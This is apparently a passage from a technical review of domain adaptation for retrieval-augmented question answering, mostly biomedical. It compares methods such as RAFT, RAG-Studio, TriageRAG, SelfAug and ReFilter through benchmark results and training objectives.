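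A safety benchmark gives stronger evidence that clinical retrieval tools can work well. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, and had physicians rate the benefit or harm of thousands of possible actions. In the current version, four widely used clinical retrieval tools had lower rates of potentially severe errors than all 20 general and medical models. Across all the systems, these rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

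More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Automatic grading may have inflated that share, because it often counted an action as missing if the response only implied it. In a much smaller study, *Promise or Precaution*, the clinicians who ran it rated 88% of OpenEvidence's answers highly for accuracy but only 73% highly for comprehensiveness. Kim and colleagues' results suggest one way retrieval could cause omissions, but Wu and colleagues did not test the tools without retrieval.

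OpenEvidence's references seem to be real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 of them and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported the tool's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven early evaluations, also found no fabricated citations, but reported that accuracy varied in complex cases.

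A real reference can still make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first without help and then with CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sources may have changed the physicians' minds, or physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

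## Training on questions generated from specialist text

Kim and colleagues improved the passages without changing the reader model. The alternative is to train the reader model on material from the field. Hospitals and publishers often have plenty of specialist text but few questions with checked answers, so researchers use a language model to write the questions. They then have to decide which questions to keep and which passages to pair with each one in training, and the choice of passages seems to matter more.

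### RAFT

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, start from questions and answers in the field where the reader will work. Each training example usually has five passages. One is an oracle passage, and the other four are distractors, which do not help to answer the question. For some questions, they leave out the oracle passage but keep the same target answer:

- fraction P of the questions: question + oracle passage + distractors → answer
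- fraction 1 − P: question + distractors only → answer

The second line describes an evidence-absent context, a set of passages that does not contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues include such contexts so that the reader memorises some answers instead of copying them all from the passages. This suits their purpose because the reader works with the same collection during training and in use.

RAFT needs a lot of supervision. Besides the questions and answers, it relies on GPT-4 to write each target answer as a chain of reasoning with word-for-word quotations from the passages. On PubMedQA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 73.3% after this training and 68.3% when the target answers left out the reasoning. A model trained on the same questions without passages scored 71.6% when tested with retrieved passages, only 1.7 points below the full RAFT method.

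The best value of P ranged from 40% to 100% across three general question sets, so on at least one of them, removing the oracle passage during training did not help. But the reader always received the oracle passage at test time, so the experiment could not show the main expected benefit, which is better answers when retrieval fails.

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on up to 1,000 questions from each of three general question sets. Each question came with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random one. Compared with training on top results alone, this mixture raised average scores by 3.2 points when the test passages were random and by 0.2 points when they were top results, so training with bad passages did not hurt performance with good ones. *DACL-RAG*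 (2025) similarly reports that a reader model whose training always included the source passage did worse with ordinary retrieval.

### RAG-Studio

*RAG-Studio* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs only a collection of specialist text, a general language model and a general retriever, without labelled questions or GPT-4.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct reads a passage and writes a question and answer from it. The retriever adds three other passages. The model then tries to answer the question twice, once with the source passage in the prompt and once with only the other three. Each time, it first labels every passage as helpful, irrelevant or misleading. It then grades its own answers against the source passage and the intended answer.

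Mao and colleagues discard the questions that the model got right and train on the failures. For each one, the model writes a better explanation with the correct answer in view. Two rules remove suspect explanations: one that does not label the source passage helpful, and one that finds more than two helpful passages when the source is missing. This leaves a preferred response w and the model's own failed response l. With m the number of tokens in w, the training minimises

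− (1/m) · log P(w) − λ · log σ( log [odds(w) / odds(l)] ), where odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

The first term teaches the preferred response. The second, with λ = 0.1, makes the failed response less likely relative to it.

After training on 3,000 generated examples, the system answered 59.2% of biomedical questions correctly, as judged by GPT-4. The untuned system scored 54.7%, a version of RAFT trained on the unfiltered synthetic questions scored 55.9%, and a reader trained on the dataset's human-written answers scored 57.5%.

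The gains over the untuned system were 4.5 points in biomedicine, 5.4 in finance, 7.3 in law and 3.4 in computing, but only 0.7 on TriviaQA. Mao and colleagues suggest that general models have already learned the Wikipedia facts behind TriviaQA and have more to gain in specialist fields. However, all four specialist sets come from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions with human-written answers, while TriviaQA's answers are short facts, so the type of question and answer changes along with the field. The biomedical questions are searches that people typed into Bing, not technical questions like those in PubMedQA.

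### How TriageRAG sorts its questions

Varshney and Yadav published TriageRAG in October 2026. Like SimRAG, it begins with general training and continues with questions that the model writes from specialist passages. The general training uses 16,000 examples. They keep a question if the model can answer it from the source passage alone. They test what the current model does with each question instead of using SimRAG's round-trip filter, which would also require the retriever to find the source passage again.

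The model answers each question four times without retrieved passages (closed-book) and four times with the top five retrieved passages (open-book). The pass rates p_cb and p_ob are the fractions of closed-book and open-book answers that are correct. The value h is 1 if the five passages include the source passage or contain the answer, and 0 otherwise. The threshold of 0.75 means three correct answers out of four.

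| Category | Condition | Training signal | Planned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | p_cb ≥ 0.75 | a little practice with the retrieved passages, to preserve existing skills | 5% |
| Solved | p_cb < 0.75, h = 1, p_ob ≥ 0.75 | the same | 15% |
| Context failure | p_cb < 0.75, h = 1, p_ob < 0.75 | the correct answer, with retrieved passages that contain the evidence | 60% |
| Retrieval failure | p_cb < 0.75, h = 0 | the correct answer, with retrieved passages that lack the evidence | 20% |

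Varshney and Yadav call the last treatment the parametric route, because the reader has to produce the answer from its weights. They would have favoured the context failures that the model gets wrong most often, but there were too few to choose from, so they used all of them and added solved questions to make up the shortfall. Solved questions were 56% of the medical training examples, not counting 2,000 general ones.

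After each round of training, the new model answers the whole pool again and the categories change. This probing took about 15 minutes per round in medicine, compared with 80 minutes for training.

Two of the categories correspond to faults described at the start of this reference: evidence not retrieved, and evidence present but unused. Misplaced trust has no category. If a model answers a question correctly from memory but incorrectly when it sees the passages, the question counts as known, whatever its open-book score, and gets little attention. This gap is strange because the results suggest that this training mainly corrects misplaced trust.

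### A question about kidney transplants

One abstract in the medical collection describes a patient whose iliac artery had narrowed near where surgeons attached a donated kidney, and calls this a rare complication. The model picks "iliac artery stenosis" as an answer and writes the question "What is a rare complication after renal transplantation?" The model can answer this question from the abstract, so the question enters the pool.

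The model gets all four attempts wrong on the closed-book test. The retriever then returns five passages, and the highest-ranked one describes 25 transplant patients with uncommon complications, including two with kidney stones. None of the five is the source abstract or contains the phrase "iliac artery stenosis", so h is 0. The model again gets all four attempts wrong with these passages, and the question counts as a retrieval failure.

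SimRAG's filter would discard this question, but Varshney and Yadav keep it. They leave the five unhelpful passages in the prompt and train the model to answer "iliac artery stenosis".

The question in this example has many correct answers, and the top passage supplies one of them, "kidney stones". A reader that gave this answer would have used the passage sensibly, but the training pushes it towards a different one. The check against the source passage confirms that an answer is correct but doesn't rule out other correct answers.

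Context failures can be ambiguous too. In another example, the question is which cancer certain omega-3 fats help to prevent, and the expected answer is breast cancer. The top passage is about colorectal tumours, but the evidence counts as present because the words "breast cancer" appear in a lower-ranked passage. A wrong answer may reflect a vague question more than the model's poor reading of the passages.

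### Results with equal training

All the second-stage methods in this table start from the same 4-billion-parameter model, after the same general stage, and draw on the same pool. Each trains on 12,000 generated questions in medicine and 6,000 in each of the other fields, plus the 2,000 general examples. Scores are percentages, and the second column shows how many of the generated questions came with passages that lacked the evidence.

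| Reader | Evidence-absent contexts (medicine / science / computing) | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, closed-book | – | 52.33 | 87.38 | 67.99 |
| Untuned, with retrieval | – | 61.65 | 85.32 | 63.60 |
| General stage only | – | 63.96 | 86.02 | 61.91 |
| SimRAG, rebuilt | 0% | 63.67 | 85.74 | 61.83 |
| RAFT-style | 20% / – / 19% | 64.10 | – | 67.28 |
| Random selection | 46% / 16% / 10% | 64.15 | 87.51 | 67.58 |
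| TriageRAG | 22% / 21% / 21% | 64.84 | 87.62 | 68.19 |
| TriageRAG, source passage added | 2% / 1% / 1% | 63.71 | 84.30 | 61.91 |

Before any tuning, retrieval raised scores by 9.3 points in medicine but lowered them by 2.1 in science and 4.4 in computer science. The medical gain came almost entirely from PubMedQA and BioASQ. Varshney and Yadav had included the abstracts behind those two sets in the collection, so the evidence was available to retrieve. Part of the loss in computer science came from formatting. With passages in the prompt, the untuned model sometimes answered in a sentence instead of giving a letter, which could account for up to 1.2 of the 4.4 points.

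The general stage raised the medical average by another 2.3 points, almost entirely because the PubMedQA score rose from 68.2 to 82.0. PubMedQA also had the largest medical gain from the general stage of the original SimRAG, and practice with the answer format may again explain part of the improvement. The general stage lowered the computer science average by 1.7 points.

SimRAG's specialist stage did not improve results in any of the three fields. TriageRAG beat SimRAG by 1.2 points in medicine, 1.9 in science and 6.4 in computer science. Over three training runs, its average leads were 1.8, 2.8 and 5.1 points respectively, and it was ahead every time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, tested only on computer science, TriageRAG led by 4.4 points.

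The medical average includes MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions with up to ten options. Every reader scored between 11% and 15% on it, close to chance, so it cannot distinguish between the methods. Without MedXpertQA, TriageRAG leads SimRAG by 1.5 points on the medical average.

The sorting contributed little at this size. Random selection, which takes any question from the pool along with whatever the retriever returned, scored within 0.1 to 0.7 points of TriageRAG. The difference was clearest on PubMedQA, where random selection scored 77.6, 81.0 and 76.8 in three runs and TriageRAG scored 81.6, 82.6 and 82.2. Almost half of the medical contexts in the random mixture lacked the evidence, so the reader trained on it may have learned to discount good abstracts as well. But the RAFT-style reader scored only 79.0 on PubMedQA with 20% evidence-absent contexts, so the proportion of such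 contexts does not fully explain the difference.

Sorting helped more with the 8-billion-parameter model, where TriageRAG averaged 69.9 over three runs and random selection averaged 68.0. Nobody has tested whether the advantage continues to grow in larger models.

### What the round-trip filter removes

In the decisive experiment, shown in the last row of the table, Varshney and Yadav kept TriageRAG's sorting, budget and unchanged retriever but put the source passage into the prompt of every retrieval-failure example. On CS-Bench, this changed 1,200 of the 8,000 training examples, and the score fell from 68.2 to 61.9, the level of SimRAG and of the general stage alone. The score fell from 87.6 to 84.3 in science and from 64.8 to 63.7 in medicine.

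Adding the source passage made the reader model perform worse, even though it provided more relevant text, because the model lost practice with passages that do not contain the answer. This suggests that more exposure to specialist writing was not the model's main need.

SimRAG's round-trip filter also removes practice at answering when the evidence is missing, because it keeps only questions whose retrieved passages contain the answer. The hit rate in the filtered training data is therefore 100%, however poor the retriever is in use. In a hypothetical comparison, two readers each answer 90% of questions correctly when the evidence is present. When it is absent, one copies an answer from the passages and is right 20% of the time, while the other answers from memory and is right 65% of the time. Both score 90% on the filtered data, so training on it does not favor the second reader. If the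 hit rate in use is 30%, the first reader scores 41% and the second 72.5%.

Another possible explanation is that the parametric route adds knowledge instead of reducing trust in the passages, since the reader has to store the fact in its weights when the passages lack the answer. This probably happens to some extent. The share of retrieval failures in the medical pool fell from 29.2% to 26.8% over the three rounds, although the retriever never changed, so the model must have learned some of the answers. But 1,200 scattered facts are unlikely to answer many of the 1,778 test questions, and random selection got most of the same benefit from about half as many evidence-absent examples.

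The benefit is also smaller than the comparison with SimRAG suggests. TriageRAG only brought the reader model back to its untuned closed-book level, scoring 87.6 against 87.4 in science and 68.2 against 68.0 in computer science. Switching retrieval off would have given nearly the same scores with no training. The reader could reach this level either by recognising bad passages or by ignoring all passages, and the published scores do not show which, because they do not separate accuracy with and without the evidence. The high PubMedQA score shows that the medical reader, at least, still uses good passages.

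Varshney and Yadav did not test adding evidence-absent contexts to the general stage alone. This control matters for the question of domain shift because, if that change had worked equally well, the remedy would not have needed any specialist text.

### Where each field's failures lie

The categories also show roughly which fault is most common in each field. These are first-round percentages of the generated questions.

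| | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 40.9 | 56.6 | 41.2 |
| Solved | 24.2 | 30.3 | 47.2 |
| Context failure | 5.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Retrieval failure | 29.2 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Source passage among the top five | 48.1 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| Evidence in any of the top five | 53.4 | 84.2 | 88.6 |

The retriever found the source passage for 48% of the medical questions. When other passages containing the answer also counted, its hit rate was 53% in medicine, compared with 84% in science and 89% in computer science.

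The model failed to use available evidence much less often. When the evidence was present and the model did not already know the answer, it failed on about 19% of questions in medicine, 17% in science and 9% in computer science. Medicine looks only slightly worse than science, where much of the material is at school level. On these figures, medicine differs from the other two fields mainly in retrieval.

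The figures probably understate reading failures, because the pool excludes every question that the model could not answer from its source passage. They also exaggerate how hard medicine is to search, because the medical collection has 950,746 passages, compared with 10,863 in science and 6,237 in computer science, and a passage is harder to find in a larger collection whatever the subject. Mao and colleagues' data have the same problem. Their retriever found 51% of the relevant biomedical passages in a collection of 287,000, and 78% of the relevant computing passages in a collection of 41,000.

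The categories did not predict where retrieval would help, although Varshney and Yadav present them as a way to diagnose a field without labelled questions. Computer science had the highest hit rate on generated questions, but retrieval lowered its test score. Medicine had the lowest hit rate and was the only field where retrieval raised the score. Generated questions come from the collection, so it always contains their evidence, but a few thousand Wikipedia passages may cover real exam questions poorly.

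The model already got about three-quarters of the generated medical multiple-choice questions and claims right, but only 4.5% of the short-answer questions. This supports the earlier suspicion that much of SimRAG's synthetic data gives practice with answer formats but little new knowledge.

### Tuning the retriever on its failures

One possible remedy for retrieval failures is to train the retriever on them. Varshney and Yadav tried this, using each failed question with its source passage as a positive example and the top-ranked wrong passage as a negative one. The training moves the question's numerical representation closer to that of the positive passage and away from that of the negative one.

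Training on the generated questions made retrieval worse in medicine. The share of questions for which the source passage reached the top five fell from 48% to 34%, and the medical average fell from 64.8 to 59.1. A further comparison isolated the retriever's effect by keeping one reader fixed and changing only the index. The reader's PubMedQA score fell from 81.4 to 61.8 and its BioASQ score from 90.9 to 83.7. In computer science, retrieval of source passages improved from 87% to 92%, but accuracy was 65.9, compared with 68.2 for the original retriever.

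The kidney question suggests why. Its source is a report of one rare complication, and the "wrong" passage is a study of several. The study is at least as relevant to a question about rare complications in general, but training pushes it away from the question. Varshney and Yadav give a similar explanation, that many failed questions are not specific to their source passage.

Synthetic questions can still be useful for training retrievers despite this failure. RAG-Studio chooses its positive and negative passages partly by whether they helped or misled the reader, and its retriever training added an average of 0.8 points to accuracy. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) reports that its synthetic data was effective for training retrieval models in experiments on 24 datasets from 15 domains. Its method takes into account that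 the same document can be a good result for one purpose and a bad one for another.

### Answering or declining when the evidence is missing

Researchers disagree about what a reader model should learn to do when its context lacks the evidence needed to answer a question. RAFT and TriageRAG train it to give the correct answer anyway. Yoran and colleagues were more cautious with their simple factual questions, removing any that a much larger model could not answer, to avoid teaching the reader to make things up. TriageRAG instead trains on its retrieval failures, which are by definition questions that the model does not reliably know the answer to.

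In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) similarly divide questions into four groups, by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. When neither source has the answer, they train the model to prefer "I don't know", even over the correct answer, because a correct answer would be a lucky guess.

Which choice is better depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs w and declining scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

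p − w·(1 − p) > 0, or p > w / (1 + w)

An exam has no penalty for wrong answers (w = 0), so a guess is always worth making. The questions that TriageRAG labels retrieval failures have a closed-book pass rate of at most one half, so declining to answer them is better whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good, which is surely true of most medical advice. Varshney and Yadav acknowledge that their method does not teach declining, and they did not measure the reader's confidence or its behaviour on unanswerable questions. Their tests reward guessing, so they cannot show the harm done by wrong guesses.

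Practice with bad passages alone does not teach reader models to decline questions they cannot answer. Sun and colleagues gave general questions to three models trained this way. Two never declined, and the third, ChatQA, declined only 10.2% of the questions that neither its own knowledge nor the passages could answer. Refusals may therefore explain less of ChatQA's poor exam results than its training data suggest. After the new training, ChatQA declined 67.9% of these questions, and its overall accuracy, counting justified refusals as correct, rose from 46.1% to 65.5%. But 38% of its refusals were on questions that its own knowledge or the passages could have answered. Sun and colleagues did not test the models on medical questions.

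*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) uses a third target, an end-of-text marker alone. One training stage teaches the model to produce it when all five passages are irrelevant, so the model stops without answering.

### What a reader forgets

Fine-tuning for retrieval can also damage the reader model's existing skills. In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned two chat models on general data for RAG, then tested them on IFEval, which measures instruction following, and on BioASQ. Each cell shows the score before tuning, after ordinary LoRA tuning, and after tuning with their remedy.

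| Model | Tuning data | IFEval | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG | 71.9 → 48.8 → 62.1 | 66.8 → 59.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RAG-Instruct | 71.9 → 63.8 → 68.0 | 66.8 → 66.5 → 70.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CRAG | 75.9 → 71.0 → 72.1 | 52.9 → 60.0 → 58.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | RAG-Instruct | 75.9 → 64.3 → 69.5 | 52.9 → 62.4 → 62.8 |

The remedy adds a term to the training loss. While a language model reads a prompt, it also predicts each next word of that prompt. SelfAug penalises the tuned model if these predictions drift away from those of the original model:

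loss = − log P(answer | prompt) + α · KL(tuned ‖ original)

KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, here over the words of the prompt, and α is usually 0.5. The penalty doesn't apply to the answer, so the model can still learn new responses. It also requires no extra training data, whereas SimRAG and TriageRAG mix in general examples.

General retrieval tuning can harm biomedical answers. After tuning on CRAG, Qwen's BioASQ score fell by 7.1 points, to below that of the original model. But the same data raised Llama's score by 7.1 points, so the gap between general and medical text does not by itself explain the harm. SelfAug recovered 5.3 of Qwen's 7.1 points without any medical text, which suggests that the model had lost a general skill. Its factual knowledge had barely changed, as its MMLU score fell only from 74.2 to 73.7. Huang and colleagues appear to report the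 best of five runs, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little.

Longer prompts made the forgetting worse. As the average training prompt grew from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the instruction-following score after ordinary tuning fell from 58.2 to 50.3. Forgetting also occurred in larger models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score fell from 83.7 to 52.9 after tuning on CRAG, and SelfAug raised it only to 62.9.

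## Changing the retriever, filtering passages and adapting at test time

Fine-tuning a reader can change its knowledge, its answer format and its trust in the passages all at once. A remedy that changes only one part of the system is a better test of where the fault lies. If the reader stays the same, the new hits resemble the old ones and the hit rate rises from h to h′, accuracy should rise by

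(h′ − h) · (a1 − a0)

If changing only the retriever improves performance, this suggests that the earlier retriever missed useful passages or returned misleading ones. If changing only the reader improves performance on the same passages, the gain comes from the reader, but not necessarily from better use of the evidence.

### Adapting the retriever and the reader separately

Gangi Reddy, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Target Domain Supervision for Open Retrieval QA*, ran this test on COVID-19 research, which had tens of thousands of papers but almost no labelled questions. They used DPR, a dense retriever trained on general questions, and RoBERTa-Large, an older kind of reader that picks out a phrase from the passage as its answer.

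They trained a question-generating model on SQuAD, a general set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and used it to generate 7.9 million questions and answers from 1.8 million passages of COVID-19 papers. To adapt the retriever, they paired each question with its source passage and treated the other passages in the same training batch as incorrect matches. To adapt the reader, they trained it on raw COVID-19 text, then on general questions and 380,000 of the synthetic ones.

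This table shows F1 for the system's first answer and for its top five answers.

| System | COVID-19, 1,775 questions | COVID-19, 111 questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General retriever and reader | 25.2 / 37.2 | 24.4 / 43.2 | 28.6 / 43.0 |
| Adapted retriever, general reader | 29.5 / 44.2 | 25.0 / 45.9 | 32.1 / 49.4 |
| Both adapted | 30.4 / 44.9 | 26.5 / 47.8 | 32.9 / 49.5 |

On BioASQ, adapting the retriever raised the top-five score by 6.4 points, and adapting the reader as well added only 0.1. For the first answer, adapting the retriever added 3.5 points and adapting the reader added 0.8. On the set of 111 questions, adapting the reader improved the first answer more than adapting the retriever did, but that set is too small to provide strong evidence.

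The reader had some trouble with specialist text. When Gangi Reddy and colleagues supplied the right document, adapting the reader raised its F1 from 62.7 to 64.7 on one COVID-19 dataset and from 31.0 to 34.7 on another. Most of that gain disappeared in the full system, presumably because the retriever often missed the right passage.

Part of the retrieval problem was specific to DPR. On BioASQ, BM25 keyword search with the general reader scored 45.5 without any adaptation, 2.5 points above general DPR.

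This method needs a large specialist collection and access to the retriever's weights, but no human-labelled data from the field. It cannot help when the collection lacks the answer, or when the answer is a conclusion that no passage states explicitly.

### Newer retrievers

A much better retriever can improve answers only slightly. In *ModernBERT + ColBERT*, Martínez Rivera and Menolascina (2025) tuned a general text encoder on 10,000 question-passage pairs from PubMedQA. The share of test questions with the right passage in the top ten rose from 37.9% to 92.8%, but with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama reader, average accuracy on the five MIRAGE sets rose only from 40.3% to 43.8%.

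The accuracy test used a sample of about 5% of PubMed, which probably lacked most of the abstracts behind PubMedQA and BioASQ, so its results can't safely be combined with the retrieval measurement. If both measurements applied to the same questions, a1 would exceed a0 by only about 6 points, and the reader would be making almost no use of the evidence. Another version of the retriever, trained with randomly chosen wrong passages, found the right passage for only 1.7% of questions, yet the MIRAGE average was still around 40%. Better retrieval could make little difference when the collection held so little of the evidence. The reader also scored below random guessing on PubMedQA with every retriever, which suggests a problem with the answer format.

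The choice of wrong passages evidently matters a great deal in retriever training, as TriageRAG's failed attempt to tune its retriever also suggested.

General retrievers have improved since DPR. *CardioEmbed* (2025) reports that the untuned general model Qwen3-8B ranked the right cardiology passage first 93.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the medical model MedTE. Tuning on cardiology text still helped, raising Qwen's figure to 99.6%, but there was little room for improvement.

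Different search methods also give similar results when the basic retriever is good. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five methods on 250 BioASQ questions, with GPT-4o-mini as both reader and judge. The best method, which rescored 30 candidates with a second model, scored 0.827 on their combined measure of passage and answer quality, compared with 0.822 for ordinary dense search. Searching with several rewordings of the question scored only 0.772, because it brought in more irrelevant passages. Their collection had only 40,181 passages, which makes retrieval easier than in all of PubMed. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* likewise found that no retriever was consistently best.

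A passage on the right subject may still lack the answer. *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026), which describes an entry in the BioASQ competition, reports that its retriever usually found relevant documents, but that answers improved substantially when the same reader model was given expert-selected evidence. Many of the retrieved documents apparently did not mention the specific entity or relationship in the question. This is a retrieval failure, but it can't be detected by counting on-topic passages.

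Replacing the retriever requires rebuilding the index, but it doesn't require access to the reader's weights. Training a new retriever also requires questions paired with relevant passages. In either case, the reader can still rely on a bad passage if the retriever returns one.

### Matching the remedy to the shift

In *To Adapt or to Annotate*, Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which remedy a new field needs. They sorted fields by whether a system trained on Wikipedia questions could handle the new inputs (questions and passages) and the new outputs (answers). A field shows label shift if only the outputs are unfamiliar, covariate shift if only the inputs are, and full shift if both are.

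To test the inputs, they compared the general retriever's score R for the right passage with its scores for a sample of passages:

p(right passage) = R(q, right passage) / Σ R(q, c)

If the retriever's scores for the passages are nearly uniform, it cannot distinguish the right passage from the others, so the inputs have shifted. A similar calculation with the reader's probabilities for candidate answers tests whether the outputs have shifted. The diagnosis requires about 100 labelled questions.

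The next table shows the reader's F1 before adaptation and after each of two remedies. The first remedy generates training questions without labels from the field, and the table gives the better of two versions. The second prompts a large language model with eight examples from the field to generate new training sentences, which become fill-in-the-blank questions.

| Test | Diagnosis | General reader | No labels | Eight examples |
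|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (trivia) | no shift | 34.6 | 38.8 | 37.7 |
| BioASQ | label shift | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Quasar-S (programming) | covariate shift | 10.2 | 21.8 | 34.2 |
| NewsQA | full shift | 18.6 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| CliCR (medical case reports) | full shift | 6.1 | 10.6 | 19.4 |

The diagnosed type of shift only loosely predicts the results. Dua and colleagues expected the eight examples to matter most under full shift. The examples helped a lot on CliCR, which has full shift, but they helped even more on Quasar-S, which has covariate shift.

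The two medical rows are more informative about the cause. Both draw on PubMed, but the general reader scored 45.4 on BioASQ and 6.1 on CliCR. Biomedical prose alone can't explain a gap that large. The retriever also found the answer half as often for CliCR as for BioASQ, and CliCR's questions are very different, since they are sentences from case reports with a phrase missing.

Two further experiments on BioASQ suggest that the type of answer mattered more than the biomedical prose. With the passages restricted to Wikipedia, the reader scored 33.5 after training on randomly chosen answers and 41.3 when the answers matched BioASQ's mix of types. Starting from a model pretrained on PubMed articles instead of web text lowered the second score to 36.7, perhaps because the model then had to adjust to general training questions.

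Dua and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers from each test set where the retrieved passages contained the words of the correct answer. In about 65% of these cases, the passages did not support the correct answer. For a question about the name of the president's office, for example, one passage mentioned the Oval Office only as the end point of a tunnel. The common method of counting reader errors by matching words, which is part of TriageRAG's sorting, therefore counts some retrieval failures as reader errors.

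Besides the labelled examples, this approach needs text from the field, a large model to write questions and access to the weights of the models it trains. It did little to help the retriever find missing evidence in biomedicine, where the eight-example method raised the retriever's hit rate on BioASQ only from 50.4% to 51.4%.

### Training the retriever and reader together

The original RAG method trains the reader and the retriever's question encoder but leaves the stored passage vectors unchanged. In *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models*, Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues (2022) also trained the passage encoder and called the result RAG-end2end.

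The reader's loss can train the retriever because the probability of an answer is a sum over passages, weighted by their retrieval scores. If a passage makes the correct answer more likely, training raises its score. But every update to the passage encoder makes the stored vectors outdated, and re-encoding the whole collection after each update would be too slow.

RAG-end2end therefore runs three processes. The main one trains the models. A second, on separate processors, re-encodes the collection with the latest passage encoder. A third then builds a new search index, which the main process loads before the cycle starts again. With 250,000 passages, each cycle took about 750 training steps, so the main process always searched a slightly old index.

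A second training task uses sentences from research paper abstracts. The retriever takes a sentence as its query, and the reader has to reconstruct that sentence from the retrieved passages alone. The collection leaves out the abstracts, so the reader can't copy the sentence.

In one example, the original sentence gave cough and fever as the most common symptoms, at 82.5% and 75%. The top passage the retriever found was on the right topic but came from a study of different patients. The reader wrote that fever and cough were most common and that 32% had difficulty breathing, a figure from that other study. This task probably teaches the system more about matching topics than about finding exact evidence.

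For COVID-19, Siriwardhana and colleagues trained on synthetic questions and tested on 2,000 human-written ones. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Exact match | F1 | Answer in top 5 passages | Answer in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in this field | 0.0 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Questions, fixed passage vectors | 3.0 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| The same, with reconstruction | 3.7 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
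| The same, starting from a separately adapted retriever | 7.4 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 30.9 |
| Joint training on questions | 8.1 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 26.9 |
| Joint training, with reconstruction | 8.3 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 31.2 |

Updating the passage vectors added 5.1 points of exact match, and reconstruction then added 0.2. Adapting the retriever separately beforehand achieved 3.7 points of the 4.7-point difference between the third and last rows, so most of the benefit on COVID-19 came from having a retriever suited to the field. Joint training mattered much more on a set of questions about conversations, where separate adaptation achieved only 1.6 of 11.7 points.

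The higher hit rate does not fully explain the COVID-19 gain. Before joint training, there were about 24% as many exact matches as questions with the answer in the top five. At that ratio, a 7.6-point rise in the hit rate should have added 1.8 points of exact match, but the actual gain was 5.1. The new hits may have supported the answer more often, or the reader may have learned to rely on passages once they became useful.

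Joint training also raised exact match from 28.1% to 40.0% on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, so the weakness it repairs is not limited to specialist fields.

The method requires a lot of computing, access to the weights of both models, and question-answer pairs, which can be synthetic. Siriwardhana and colleagues used six graphics processors for fairly small collections. Training also can't supply evidence that is missing from the collection. Even after the full training, none of the top 20 passages contained the answer for 69% of the COVID-19 questions.

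### Filtering passages inside the reader

Kim and colleagues' expert-trained filter removes whole passages before the reader sees them. ReFilter, which Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, published in February, works on single tokens and never puts the passages in the prompt. A separate encoder turns each passage token into a vector c_j, and the system adds a weighted combination of these vectors to the reader's internal state h:

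γ_j = σ(W · [c_j ; h] + b)

w_j = μ_j · γ_j

h_new = h + α · LayerNorm( Σ w_j · c_j )

The gate γ_j is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on both the token and the question. The weight μ_j depends only on the token's position, so the system can learn, for instance, that the top-ranked passage is usually the most useful. A single learned number, α, sets the overall strength. Training rewards correct answers and penalises a high average gate:

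loss = − log P(answer) + λ · average γ

Because LayerNorm rescales the gated sum, the gate can weight some tokens more than others but can't weaken the whole signal when every passage is useless. If every gate is halved, the sum is halved too, but LayerNorm restores its size and the reader receives the same signal. When Chen and colleagues replaced one-third and two-thirds of the text with irrelevant material, ReFilter lost less accuracy than the other methods. They did not report a test in which all the text was irrelevant.

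ReFilter trained its filter on 150,000 general examples, left the reader's weights unchanged, and then tested the filter on the five MIRAGE sets without training it on medical data. The last two columns of this table show ReFilter's gain over ordinary retrieval in medicine and on four general sets.

| Reader | Medicine, closed-book | Ordinary retrieval | ReFilter | Gain, medicine | Gain, general |
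|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.9 | 30.9 | 32.3 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2 | 60.1 | 61.7 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.8 | 48.3 | 51.1 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0 | 69.1 | 70.0 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

ReFilter's average gain is 1.7 points in medicine and 1.3 on the general sets, so D is slightly positive. The comparison is rough because the medical scores are accuracies and the general ones are F1. Still, ReFilter should have helped much less in medicine if general training did not transfer to medical questions. TRIO-8B, which Ren and colleagues also trained only on general questions, had similar success on PubMedQA.

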